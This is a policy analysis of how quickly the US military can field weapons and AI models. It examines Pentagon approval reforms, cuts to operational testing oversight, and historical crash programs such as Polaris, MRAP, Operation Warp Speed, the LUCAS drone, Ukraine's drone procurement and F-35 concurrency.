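Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered an end to the 22-year-old JCIDS in August 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) set out the details in November. The services now approve their own requirements. The Joint Staff reviews only what the law requires, and has 15 days and one round of comments for each document.

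Those 15 days aren't comparable to the best-known estimate for the old process, 852 days, because that estimate includes drafting and the Navy's own reviews, which the services still have to do in some form. It comes from *Report on Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS)*, in which Mansouri, McGrath and colleagues (2022) used data on 20 Navy documents to simulate how long a program needed to get both documents approved. The first took 516 days on average and the second 336, excluding the study of alternatives in between. The guideline for joint review alone was 103 days, and none of the documents sampled for GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021) met it.

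Nobody can say exactly how long joint review used to take, because the Joint Staff's database was unreliable. If someone opened a document after its approval, the system could replace the approval date with the date it was opened. One Army document appeared to have taken about 800 days to approve, although the Army had withdrawn it. Any future estimate of time saved will therefore rely on an unreliable baseline.

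The Navy data allow a rough estimate. Answering comments took 36 percent of the time, and review by one of the joint boards took another 21 percent. If a document that concerns only one service now skips both steps, approval time falls from 852 days to roughly a year. For a weapon that then takes 12 years from program start to IOC, the total drops from 14.3 years to 13, a speed-up of 1.1. GAO's average would not change, because GAO starts counting at program start, which can't happen until officials have approved the requirements.

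Even this may be too generous, since the services can add their own comment rounds. One Air Force document spent more than six months at a step with a two-week guideline while Air Force officials argued about the program's funding priority. The delay was counted as JCIDS time, but officials could have the same argument just as easily without JCIDS. The services' detailed plans for reforming their own processes were not due until about August 2026, nine months after the order.

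Better measurements come from Special Operations Command, which created its own shorter process before these reforms. AIRC (2024), a university research center that works for the Pentagon, found that the command approved 15 rapid documents in an average of 85 days, compared with 157 days for five full-length documents. However, the command may have used the rapid documents for simpler purchases. As of 2022, Mansouri and colleagues reported no significant equipment compatibility problems as a result of the shorter process.

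Middle-tier programs are another comparison, because they have been able to skip JCIDS for years. One Army program in the 2021 sample withdrew from JCIDS for that reason. GAO found that immature technology still delayed many middle-tier programs. Skipping the requirements review may have let these programs start earlier, but it didn't make their technology mature any faster.

### Who decides under the new acquisition strategy

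The Acquisition Transformation Strategy, also from November 2025, has five pillars, each with near-term and long-term actions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (2025). Most relevant to approvals, it creates portfolio acquisition executives, each with authority over a group of related programs. A program manager who wants to trade some range for earlier delivery might need one official's consent instead of several.

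Each military department had until January 7, 2026 to submit a plan for putting all major acquisition under such executives within two years, according to Carahsoft's *Memorandum Transforming the Defense Acquisition System into the Warfighting Acquisition System*. The Air Force began by converting five existing program offices, including those for fighters, weapons and propulsion, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing*.

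The reforms change who decides, but that doesn't show that decisions take less time. In July 2026 GAO reported that the Pentagon was still carrying out the reforms and had struggled to carry out earlier ones with the same aim. A fair test would compare how long the new executives and their predecessors took to approve a change, but it would be premature before the two-year transition ends.

The yearly budget process also continues. The November requirements order set up a reserve of money for urgent joint problems, starting with the fiscal 2027 budget. Officials still decide how to spend the reserve during the annual budget review, and Congress still has to appropriate the money. The same order forbade new layers of review but created a board to match money to problems and an office to run experiments. These could become new layers if programs often have to wait for them.

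### New AI models within 30 days

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted in Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and to make that ability a primary criterion when it buys AI. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not set by law.

Before software can run on a military network, officials have to authorize it. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, writes that this routinely takes three to six months or longer, so meeting the target would make authorization at least three to six times faster. The Army also has to assess computers in the field separately, because approval for its office networks doesn't cover them.

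Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise, and would prefer a standing certification that all the services accept. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine failures, the Navy can run its own evaluation without even looking at the evidence. Also, if the board acts only at its monthly meetings, an obstacle that appears the day after one meeting could use up the whole 30-day deadline waiting for the next.

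The board also can't waive the duties that Congress added in the defense act for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon must write an AI security policy that covers threats such as model tampering, and set up a team to develop performance standards and testing procedures. Evaluators therefore have more work to do in the shorter time the strategy allows.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago, but they report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. In May it increased the number of companies authorized to supply frontier AI for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. If each company released a new model every two months, evaluators would face 48 models a year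 instead of six.

The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete in April, according to an October GAO report covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. The new strategy didn't cause the staff shortage, which a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board can't fix.

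### Preparing, waiting and deciding

Approval time is spent preparing the papers, waiting for someone's attention, and making the decision. AI can speed up the preparation, but the rest depends mostly on rules, staffing and whether the officials agree.

The first of the two JCIDS documents took about 427 days in the Navy study's data, and Mansouri and colleagues guessed that as much as 80 percent of JCIDS time was waiting. For example, one joint board had a 14-day target for a review that needed only a one-day meeting.

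| Case | Days of work | Days of waiting | Total days | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original process | 85 | 342 | 427 | 1 |
| Work ten times faster | 9 | 342 | 351 | 1.22 |
| Waits cut in half | 85 | 171 | 256 | 1.67 |
| Both | 9 | 171 | 180 | 2.37 |

The second row somewhat overstates what AI could do, because it includes the decisions themselves as work. Still, an official who only halved the waits would save more than twice as many days as AI that wrote the papers ten times faster.

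How to shorten a wait depends on its cause. If documents are sitting in a queue, more reviewers would help. Reviewing urgent documents first also works, as the Pentagon did under JCIDS, but this can't speed up every document.

Other delays come from fixed dates. Suppose officials settle the budget every September. A team that uses AI to finish its papers in August instead of October would gain a year, but finishing in May instead of August would gain it nothing. Faster preparation would therefore help some programs a lot and others not at all, and an average would not show this difference.

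AI could also shorten waits indirectly by improving the documents submitted for review. In GAO's 2021 sample, the Joint Staff returned one Army document because a section was missing, which delayed it by about 30 days. Software could have caught the omission in seconds. But reviewers can use AI too, and if they send three times as many comments, the service has to answer them all.

Decisions are slow mainly when officials disagree. The Air Force officials who spent six months arguing about funding probably had enough analysis, but they wanted the money for different programs. AI might show them the consequences of each choice, but some programs would still not get the money. Replicator slowed for a similar reason, because the services insisted on their own contracting arrangements.

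### Fewer people to oversee testing

The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, oversees trials that the services run and reports to Congress on whether weapons work. Congress created it in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop any functions that the law didn't require or that duplicated other work.

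Members of the Senate and House armed services committees wrote in a letter that the cuts removed about 74 percent of the staff and almost 80 percent of the budget (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The letter cites GAO for a drop from 126 civilian posts to 30, but the rows of GAO's table add up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026.

The order left the legal requirement for operational testing in place. But the office had fewer people, so it cut the number of programs it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The programs it dropped included the Army's new rifle, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. GAO's table shows that the office went from about three programs per post to almost six, then back to about four after it added posts.

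Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office oversees only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. Some of its staff worry that the services could use the middle tier to avoid certain tests. If the services do, some of that route's apparent speed would come from doing less testing, which might or might not be a good trade.

GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes but also disrupted work. The office lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped, and it lost secure rooms for handling classified information. Some staff took on programs in fields they didn't know. They told GAO that the loss of expertise made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". These officials were describing a risk rather than a known failure, and they have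 an interest in a larger office.

"Undocumented" faults can distort measurements of fielding time. If nobody records a fault before IOC, the program may reach IOC on schedule or even early and appear as a success in the standard records. The repairs come later, after the period most studies cover. Outsiders may also find the pattern harder to notice because, according to the letter, the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31, 2026.

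### Do approvals last only as long as leaders want them?

People who expect rapid fielding can reasonably cite these events. Two memos ended JCIDS after 22 years, and the testing office lost most of its civilian posts within about a month. If war seemed close, or if AI made delay much more harmful, leaders could presumably cut further. Approvals are therefore a less fixed limit on fielding speed than physical work is.

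Members of Congress also have a say, and they don't always agree with the Pentagon. After the cuts, Congress required the defense secretary to request enough money each year for the testing office to carry out its legal duties. Congress can also change the law on testing or appropriations, but it has to pass a bill, which takes longer than issuing a memo when legislators disagree.

Removing an approval also does not guarantee earlier delivery. Completed programs since 1962 went no faster when oversight was looser, according to the Dwyer study. One possible reason is that reviews ran alongside technical work that took just as long. Another is that some reviews prevented mistakes that would have caused longer delays later. The officials who wrote JCIDS documents told GAO that answering comments was not a hindrance and that the comments improved their documents, even though this step usually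 took the longest.

A three-month review that sometimes prevents a two-year redesign saves time on average if it does so in more than one case out of eight. A review of a crewed aircraft could easily meet that standard, but a review of an AI model that staff can replace in a day probably couldn't. Time is the wrong measure for some checks, though, because an error by a model that helps choose targets can kill people before anyone replaces it.

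Evaluation can also speed up the use of AI by building operators' trust. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if no one has mapped how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. The Pentagon could then meet its 30-day deadline with a tool that units avoid. Steckler likewise expects trust to determine how widely the military uses AI, and wants testing and oversight "modernized, not eliminated".

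This is better than keeping every review or abolishing them all, but harder to carry out. Someone has to find out which checks catch serious faults, and the old JCIDS database couldn't reliably show when a document had passed. Modernizing testing also takes longer than cutting staff. By August 2026 the Pentagon had not addressed any of GAO's 13 testing recommendations from December 2025, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

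## Crash and wartime programs that overlapped or skipped stages

The Pentagon changed its approval process too recently for anyone to know how much sooner weapons will arrive. Emergency programs are better evidence, because most of them delivered long ago. In four American cases, officials overlapped stages, reused old designs or bought from several makers at once. The products reached users after about a year in three cases and after four years in the other, all without advanced AI, but some part of each program stayed slow.

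| Program | Start | In use | Time | What saved time | What stayed slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris missile | Navy commitment, December 1956 | First patrol, November 1960 | 47 months | Parallel development of subsystems | Flight tests |
| MRAP armored vehicle | Request for bids, November 2006 | 1,500 in Iraq, December 2007 | 13 months | Existing designs, nine makers, top priority | The decision to buy |
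| Moderna vaccine, under Operation Warp Speed | Design, January 2020 | Authorization, December 2020 | 11 months | Production before trial results | The large trial, then output |
| LUCAS drone | Contract, summer 2025 | First combat, February 2026 | Under a year | A copied design | Production in quantity |

### The Polaris missile

Polaris was the first American ballistic missile for submarines. The Navy's Special Projects Office, under Admiral William Raborn, divided the work into a missile, a launcher, navigation, fire control and the submarine. The office fixed how the parts had to fit together and let contractors develop them all at once, with backups for the riskiest. The missile's designers sized it for a light warhead that scientists had promised but not yet built. To save time on the submarine, shipbuilders cut apart one already under construction and inserted a 130-foot section for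 the missiles.

Flight testing took 22 of the 47 months, from the first flight to the first launch from a submerged submarine. The first five test missiles failed.

The Navy also accepted a range of 1,200 nautical miles instead of the 1,500 it had wanted, and left the longer range for a later version. The warhead turned out to be unreliable. By one 1966 estimate, three quarters of the stock of one version of it would not have worked. Measuring only the time to the first patrol would not reveal that fault.

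The Navy advertised the Polaris missile program as a triumph of PERT, a scheduling method related to critical-path analysis. Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist, concluded in *The Polaris System Development* (1972) that PERT did little for the engineering and mainly helped keep outsiders from interfering. If he is right, the program office may have saved more time through its independence than through PERT.

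### MRAP vehicles

Mine-resistant ambush-protected (MRAP) vehicles have a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast of a roadside bomb. The design was decades old, and several companies already had suitable models. In January 2007 the Pentagon gave contracts to nine of them and tested samples. It ordered vehicles from the companies whose samples did well before testing was finished. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority that May. By mid-2009 factories had built about 16,000.

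Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant, ambush-protected (MRAP) vehicles in February 2005. The Pentagon asked for bids 21 months later, so more than 60 percent of the wait between the request and the first 1,500 vehicles in Iraq passed before the program existed. Faster engineering could not have shortened that part of the wait, because the engineering was already done.

Overlapping testing with fielding caused problems in this program too. Testers found faults in vehicles that units already had, and the heavy models were unsuited to Afghan roads, so the Pentagon had to order a lighter one in 2009.

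### Operation Warp Speed

Moderna and government scientists settled on the design of their COVID-19 vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Authorization came roughly 340 days later. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only about two days, so this may be the clearest example of the bottleneck argument.

Before the COVID-19 vaccines, the mumps vaccine had been the fastest to develop, at about four years. Part of the difference in speed came from earlier research on related viruses. The rest came from Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine program. It backed six candidates and paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked, accepting that it would have to throw away the doses of any that failed.

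The large trial was still slow, taking Moderna about four months. Enough of its 30,000 volunteers had to catch the virus in daily life for researchers to compare the two groups. More volunteers would have shortened that wait, but not the 28 days between doses or the two months of safety data that regulators wanted after the second dose. Even with unlimited volunteers, the trial would have taken about three months.

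Production was the next limit. The program aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month.

### The LUCAS drone

The Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) is an American copy of Iran's Shahed-136, a cheap drone that flies into its target and explodes. Its maker, SpektreWorks, may have as few as fifteen employees. According to Steckler, the company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 through a program that Congress and the Pentagon use to buy innovative products quickly. Stone, Jeans and Roulette (2026) report that the Pentagon unveiled the drone in July 2025 and that it was in combat in Iran eight months later. US forces fired it alongside Tomahawk cruise missiles on February 28, 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026).

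Much of the design work came before the contract. Wrecked Shaheds recovered by Ukrainian troops served as the model, according to Defense One's *Ukraine is helping the US catch up with modern warfare* (2025). Parsch (2025), in *SpektreWorks LUCAS*, thinks the weapon is most likely an armed version of a target drone that SpektreWorks already made for air-defense training. The choice of start date also makes the program look faster. Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine in the autumn of 2022. If the need for an American equivalent was clear by then, fielding took about three and a half years.

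More than two weeks after the first strike, mass production of the LUCAS drone was still only a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). Altman (2026) reports in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* that in November the robotics company Machina had a $9 million contract to prove that its robots could build the drone at remote sites. If that works, it would be a small but real test of the claim that robots can shorten production.

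### Top priority doesn't scale

Polaris was as ambitious as most modern programs and took half as long as the eight years typical today, so a good deal of the usual delay must be a choice. The share is harder to estimate because part of the speed came from taking resources from other programs. Armor steel and heavy tires ran short in 2007, and the MRAP's priority rating let its makers take them first. Raborn could likewise recruit people whom other offices wanted. A military can do this for a few programs at a time, but if it gave top priority to all of its roughly 100 major efforts, none would get materials or people ahead of the others.

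Copying designs, using multiple suppliers and starting production early are less subject to this problem. They require money and a tolerance for waste, both of which a rich country can extend to many programs.

### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine has come closest to acquiring a whole class of weapons at wartime speed. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* relies largely on interviews to estimate how long each stage took before and after Russia's 2022 invasion.

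| Stage | Before 2022 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 3 to 6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3 to 20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1 to 2 years | Up to 3 months; often 2 weeks for drones |
| Contracting | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Manufacture and delivery | 2 to 5 years | 3 to 12 months |

Ukraine saved most of the time by buying products that private companies had already developed, instead of waiting for state design bureaus. The best-known change, faster testing and approval, sped up that stage by a factor of 26 to 52 for drones but explains little of the total saving. Before the invasion, the shortest times for each stage added up to almost seven years. Cutting only testing and approval, from one year to two weeks, would have left nearly six years. Comparing prewar and wartime times exaggerates the gain, since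 the old figures include missiles and other complex weapons, and officials told CSIS that some of the longest projects were little more than vehicles for corruption.

For a drone, the whole path now takes about six months to a little over two years. Manufacture and delivery account for nearly half of that time, up from less than a third.

Drone makers send their requests to a directorate of the General Staff, which runs the tests and issues the approval. More recently, the government stopped requiring state quality inspection for tactical drones and now accepts the manufacturer's own certificate, according to *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry counts over 500 drone makers, up from seven at the start of the invasion. The shortened approval is valid only in wartime, and officials expect every system to go through the full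 process once the fighting stops.

Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and planned 7 million for 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. In July 2026 President Zelensky put production at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Such statements may mix capacity with output, but purchases have also grown. Powers (2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*) reports that by October the defense ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received 3.7 times as many. Deliveries may have grown less than orders because factories are now the limit, or because recent orders are not due yet.

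### Why two weeks of testing can be enough

Units can stop using a cheap drone that fails, and combat provides more trials than any test range could. Steckler puts Ukraine's use at about 9,000 drones a day. At that rate, its units fly 299 drones in under an hour, which is as many as testers would need to show a failure rate below 1 percent. But those drones are many different models, flown in uncontrolled conditions.

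Long tests would also lose much of their value. Ukrainian drone operators told CSIS that each side often needs less than a week to find a way to trick the other's algorithms, for example by putting tires on top of a tank (CSIS's *Closing the Loop*). Drone targeting software that spent a year in trials would therefore be prepared for tricks that were a year out of date.

A low price is not enough to justify skipping tests, though, because the consequences of a failure in use matter more than the price of the item. The M16 rifle was cheap, and the military rushed it to Vietnam, where it jammed in firefights. Steckler notes that the Army also issued untested body armor in the early 2000s. The person relying on a rifle or a vest may die if it fails, while the pilot of a scouting drone is usually some distance away and can launch another.

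More complex weapons take longer to develop, as Ukraine's missiles show. The Palyanitsa cruise missile went from concept to prototype in a year and a half, which CSIS considers fast, and its designers could probably draw on earlier work on engines and rockets.

In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Branko Ruzic (2026) doubts that other countries can copy Ukraine's system in peacetime. He argues that Ukrainians accept the risks and loose rules because their country may not survive otherwise. He thinks other countries can still adopt particular methods, such as placing engineers with combat units and tying contracts to performance in battle. His doubt seems right about the system as a whole, but LUCAS is a partial counterexample, because the United States signed the contract without facing a threat to its existence.

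### F-35s built before testing ended

The F-35 fighter is the standard cautionary example of concurrency. Lockheed Martin began production in 2007, when flight testing had barely started. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the early start "acquisition malpractice". The Pentagon approved full-rate production only in March 2024, after the company had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft.

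The rationale for overlapping testing and production was that computer models would predict the aircraft's behavior so well that tests would only confirm the design. But engineers found flaws during testing. In 2010, for instance, a main bulkhead of the F-35B, the version that lands vertically, cracked about 1,500 hours into a ground test planned to run for 16,000. Engineers had to redesign the part and strengthen aircraft that Lockheed had already built.

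GAO reported in 2013 that the Pentagon would buy 289 F-35s for $57.8 billion before developmental flight tests ended, and that refitting early aircraft would cost an estimated $1.7 billion. If the two figures cover roughly the same aircraft, the refits added about 3 percent to the purchase price. This is much less than the program's reputation suggests, but the estimate was early and excludes the time that aircraft spent in workshops or flying without their full capabilities. In 2017 officials considered leaving 108 of the Air Force's older F-35s without an upgrade they needed for combat, because new jets seemed a better use of the money.

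The F-35 program has since repeated the pattern with a new onboard computer, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3). Lockheed installed it in new aircraft before its software worked, and the Pentagon refused to accept those aircraft for a year. In July 2024 the Pentagon began accepting jets with reduced software, as Defense One (2025) reports. Two years later these jets still couldn't fly in combat, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025*. Lockheed kept delivering aircraft, but the overlap did not give squadrons usable fighters any sooner.

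Nobody knows what all the later corrections to the F-35 will cost, but with 2,470 aircraft planned, even a small repair to each would be expensive in total. The Edge Singapore reports that every production lot since 2018 has included aircraft with major departures from their specifications and a promise of later repair. Some had parts that would wear out before the required 8,000 flight hours. GAO asked the Pentagon to track the combined risks and costs. The Pentagon replied in February 2026 that, because of the expense, it would not set up a tracking system until it better understood the benefits.

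### Concurrency and cost growth

Broader studies don't find that overlap reliably leads to outcomes like the F-35's. The Congressional Budget Office compared major programs in 1988 and found no strong relationship between how much they overlapped development with production and how far they fell behind schedule. In *Cost Implications of Design/Build Concurrency* (2011), Birchler, Christle and Groo likewise found that overlap did not reliably predict cost growth.

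These results rule out the claim that overlapping stages always fails, but they don't prove that overlap is harmless or establish when it works. Sensible managers overlap stages when they expect few faults and avoid doing so when the technology is new, so the risky programs that would have suffered most from overlap may have had little of it.

### The condition under which overlap pays

Suppose a program starts production before testing ends. The gain is T, the months saved, multiplied by V, the amount that leaders would pay to have the weapon a month sooner. The risk is that testers then find a serious fault, which has a chance f. If they do, the manufacturer has to rework the n units it has already built, at a cost of r each, and the rework delays the weapon by D months. Overlap pays if

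V × T > f × (n × r + V × D)

The cost of correcting the design itself doesn't appear, because the program would have to pay it either way.

If only time matters, the condition reduces to T > f × D. An overlap that saves 18 months is worthwhile even if a fault is certain, as long as the rework takes less than 18 months. In peacetime, money is usually the reason overlap is a bad bargain.

In a hypothetical fighter program, overlapping testing with production saves 18 months, each worth $20 million, for a total of $360 million. But the manufacturer builds 100 aircraft before testing ends, and there is a 50 percent chance of a fault that costs $10 million per aircraft to fix and delays the program by six months. The expected loss is $560 million.

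| Case | Value of time saved | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original overlap | 360 | 560 | −200 |
| Only 30 aircraft built before testing ends | 360 | 210 | +150 |
| Chance of a late fault falls to 20 percent | 360 | 224 | +136 |
| Rework costs $6 million per aircraft and takes 4 months | 360 | 340 | +20 |
| Both of those improvements | 360 | 136 | +224 |
| War makes each month worth $100 million | 1,800 | 800 | +1,000 |

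(All amounts are in millions of dollars.)

The approach in the second row needs no new technology. Low-rate production is meant to keep output small until testing is nearly over, which preserves most of the time saved and limits the damage if the tests find faults. But the F-35 program built hundreds of aircraft during low-rate production.

The last row shows why Warp Speed was such a good bet. Around the turn of 2021, COVID-19 was killing about 3,000 Americans a day, so saving a month mattered far more than wasting a warehouse of vaccine that didn't work. Rework was also simple, because failed doses could be thrown away instead of refitted. Saving a month mattered less for the F-35, because the Air Force still had older fighters that could do much of its job.

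### What AI could change

AI could lower f by finding faults before production starts. It might compare a new design with every recorded failure of similar parts, or identify the few physical tests most likely to reveal a problem so engineers can run those first. The F-35's bulkhead is a reason for caution, because its designers also trusted their models. If AI makes managers more confident without improving the predictions, they will overlap more stages without lowering f. Using AI to attempt less conventional aircraft could even raise f.

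Cheap redesign only partly lowers r and D. AI may design a stronger bulkhead in an afternoon, but mechanics still have to take apart each finished aircraft to fit it, which is why the table lowers the rework cost only to $6 million. If a software update can fix the fault, sending it to 100 aircraft costs little more than sending it to one. D can still be long, though. TR-3 was three years late because of both hardware and software problems.

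AI would also affect the left side of the condition. Overlap can't save more time than testing takes, so if AI shortened a three-year test stage to one year, starting production early could save at most one year. The savings from the two replies to the bottleneck argument, faster testing and overlap, therefore can't be fully added together. But if technology moved many times faster than today, as Davidson expects, each month of delay would matter more. V would rise, and leaders might rationally run programs in ways that look reckless now.

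Expendable drones already meet the condition easily, with or without AI. AI would probably make the largest difference for cruise missiles and uncrewed jets, where rework is expensive but a missed fault doesn't kill a pilot.

### Failed crash programs

People remember Polaris because it worked, and a list of fast programs drawn from weapons in service would leave out failures such as the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Sergeant York used some of the same shortcuts as the MRAP. It combined an existing tank chassis, proven guns and a radar derived from the F-16's, and the Army ordered production before testing was over. The radar had trouble telling helicopters from the ground around them. The Pentagon canceled the program in 1985, after spending about $1.8 billion and receiving about 50 vehicles.

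Operation Warp Speed gives a fairer count, because the government chose its six candidates before it knew the results. Two were authorized by the end of 2020. AstraZeneca's was never authorized in the United States. A program that backed one of the six at random would have had a one in three chance of an authorized vaccine that year.

Failures can also be overrepresented. Auditors study expensive ones like the F-35 for decades, while hardly anyone writes about a program that began production a few months early and found nothing wrong. To get an unbiased success rate, researchers would have to start from a list made before the outcomes were known. The program that funded LUCAS has awarded contracts since 2022, and its full list of winners, including those whose products never reached a unit, would be a good starting point.
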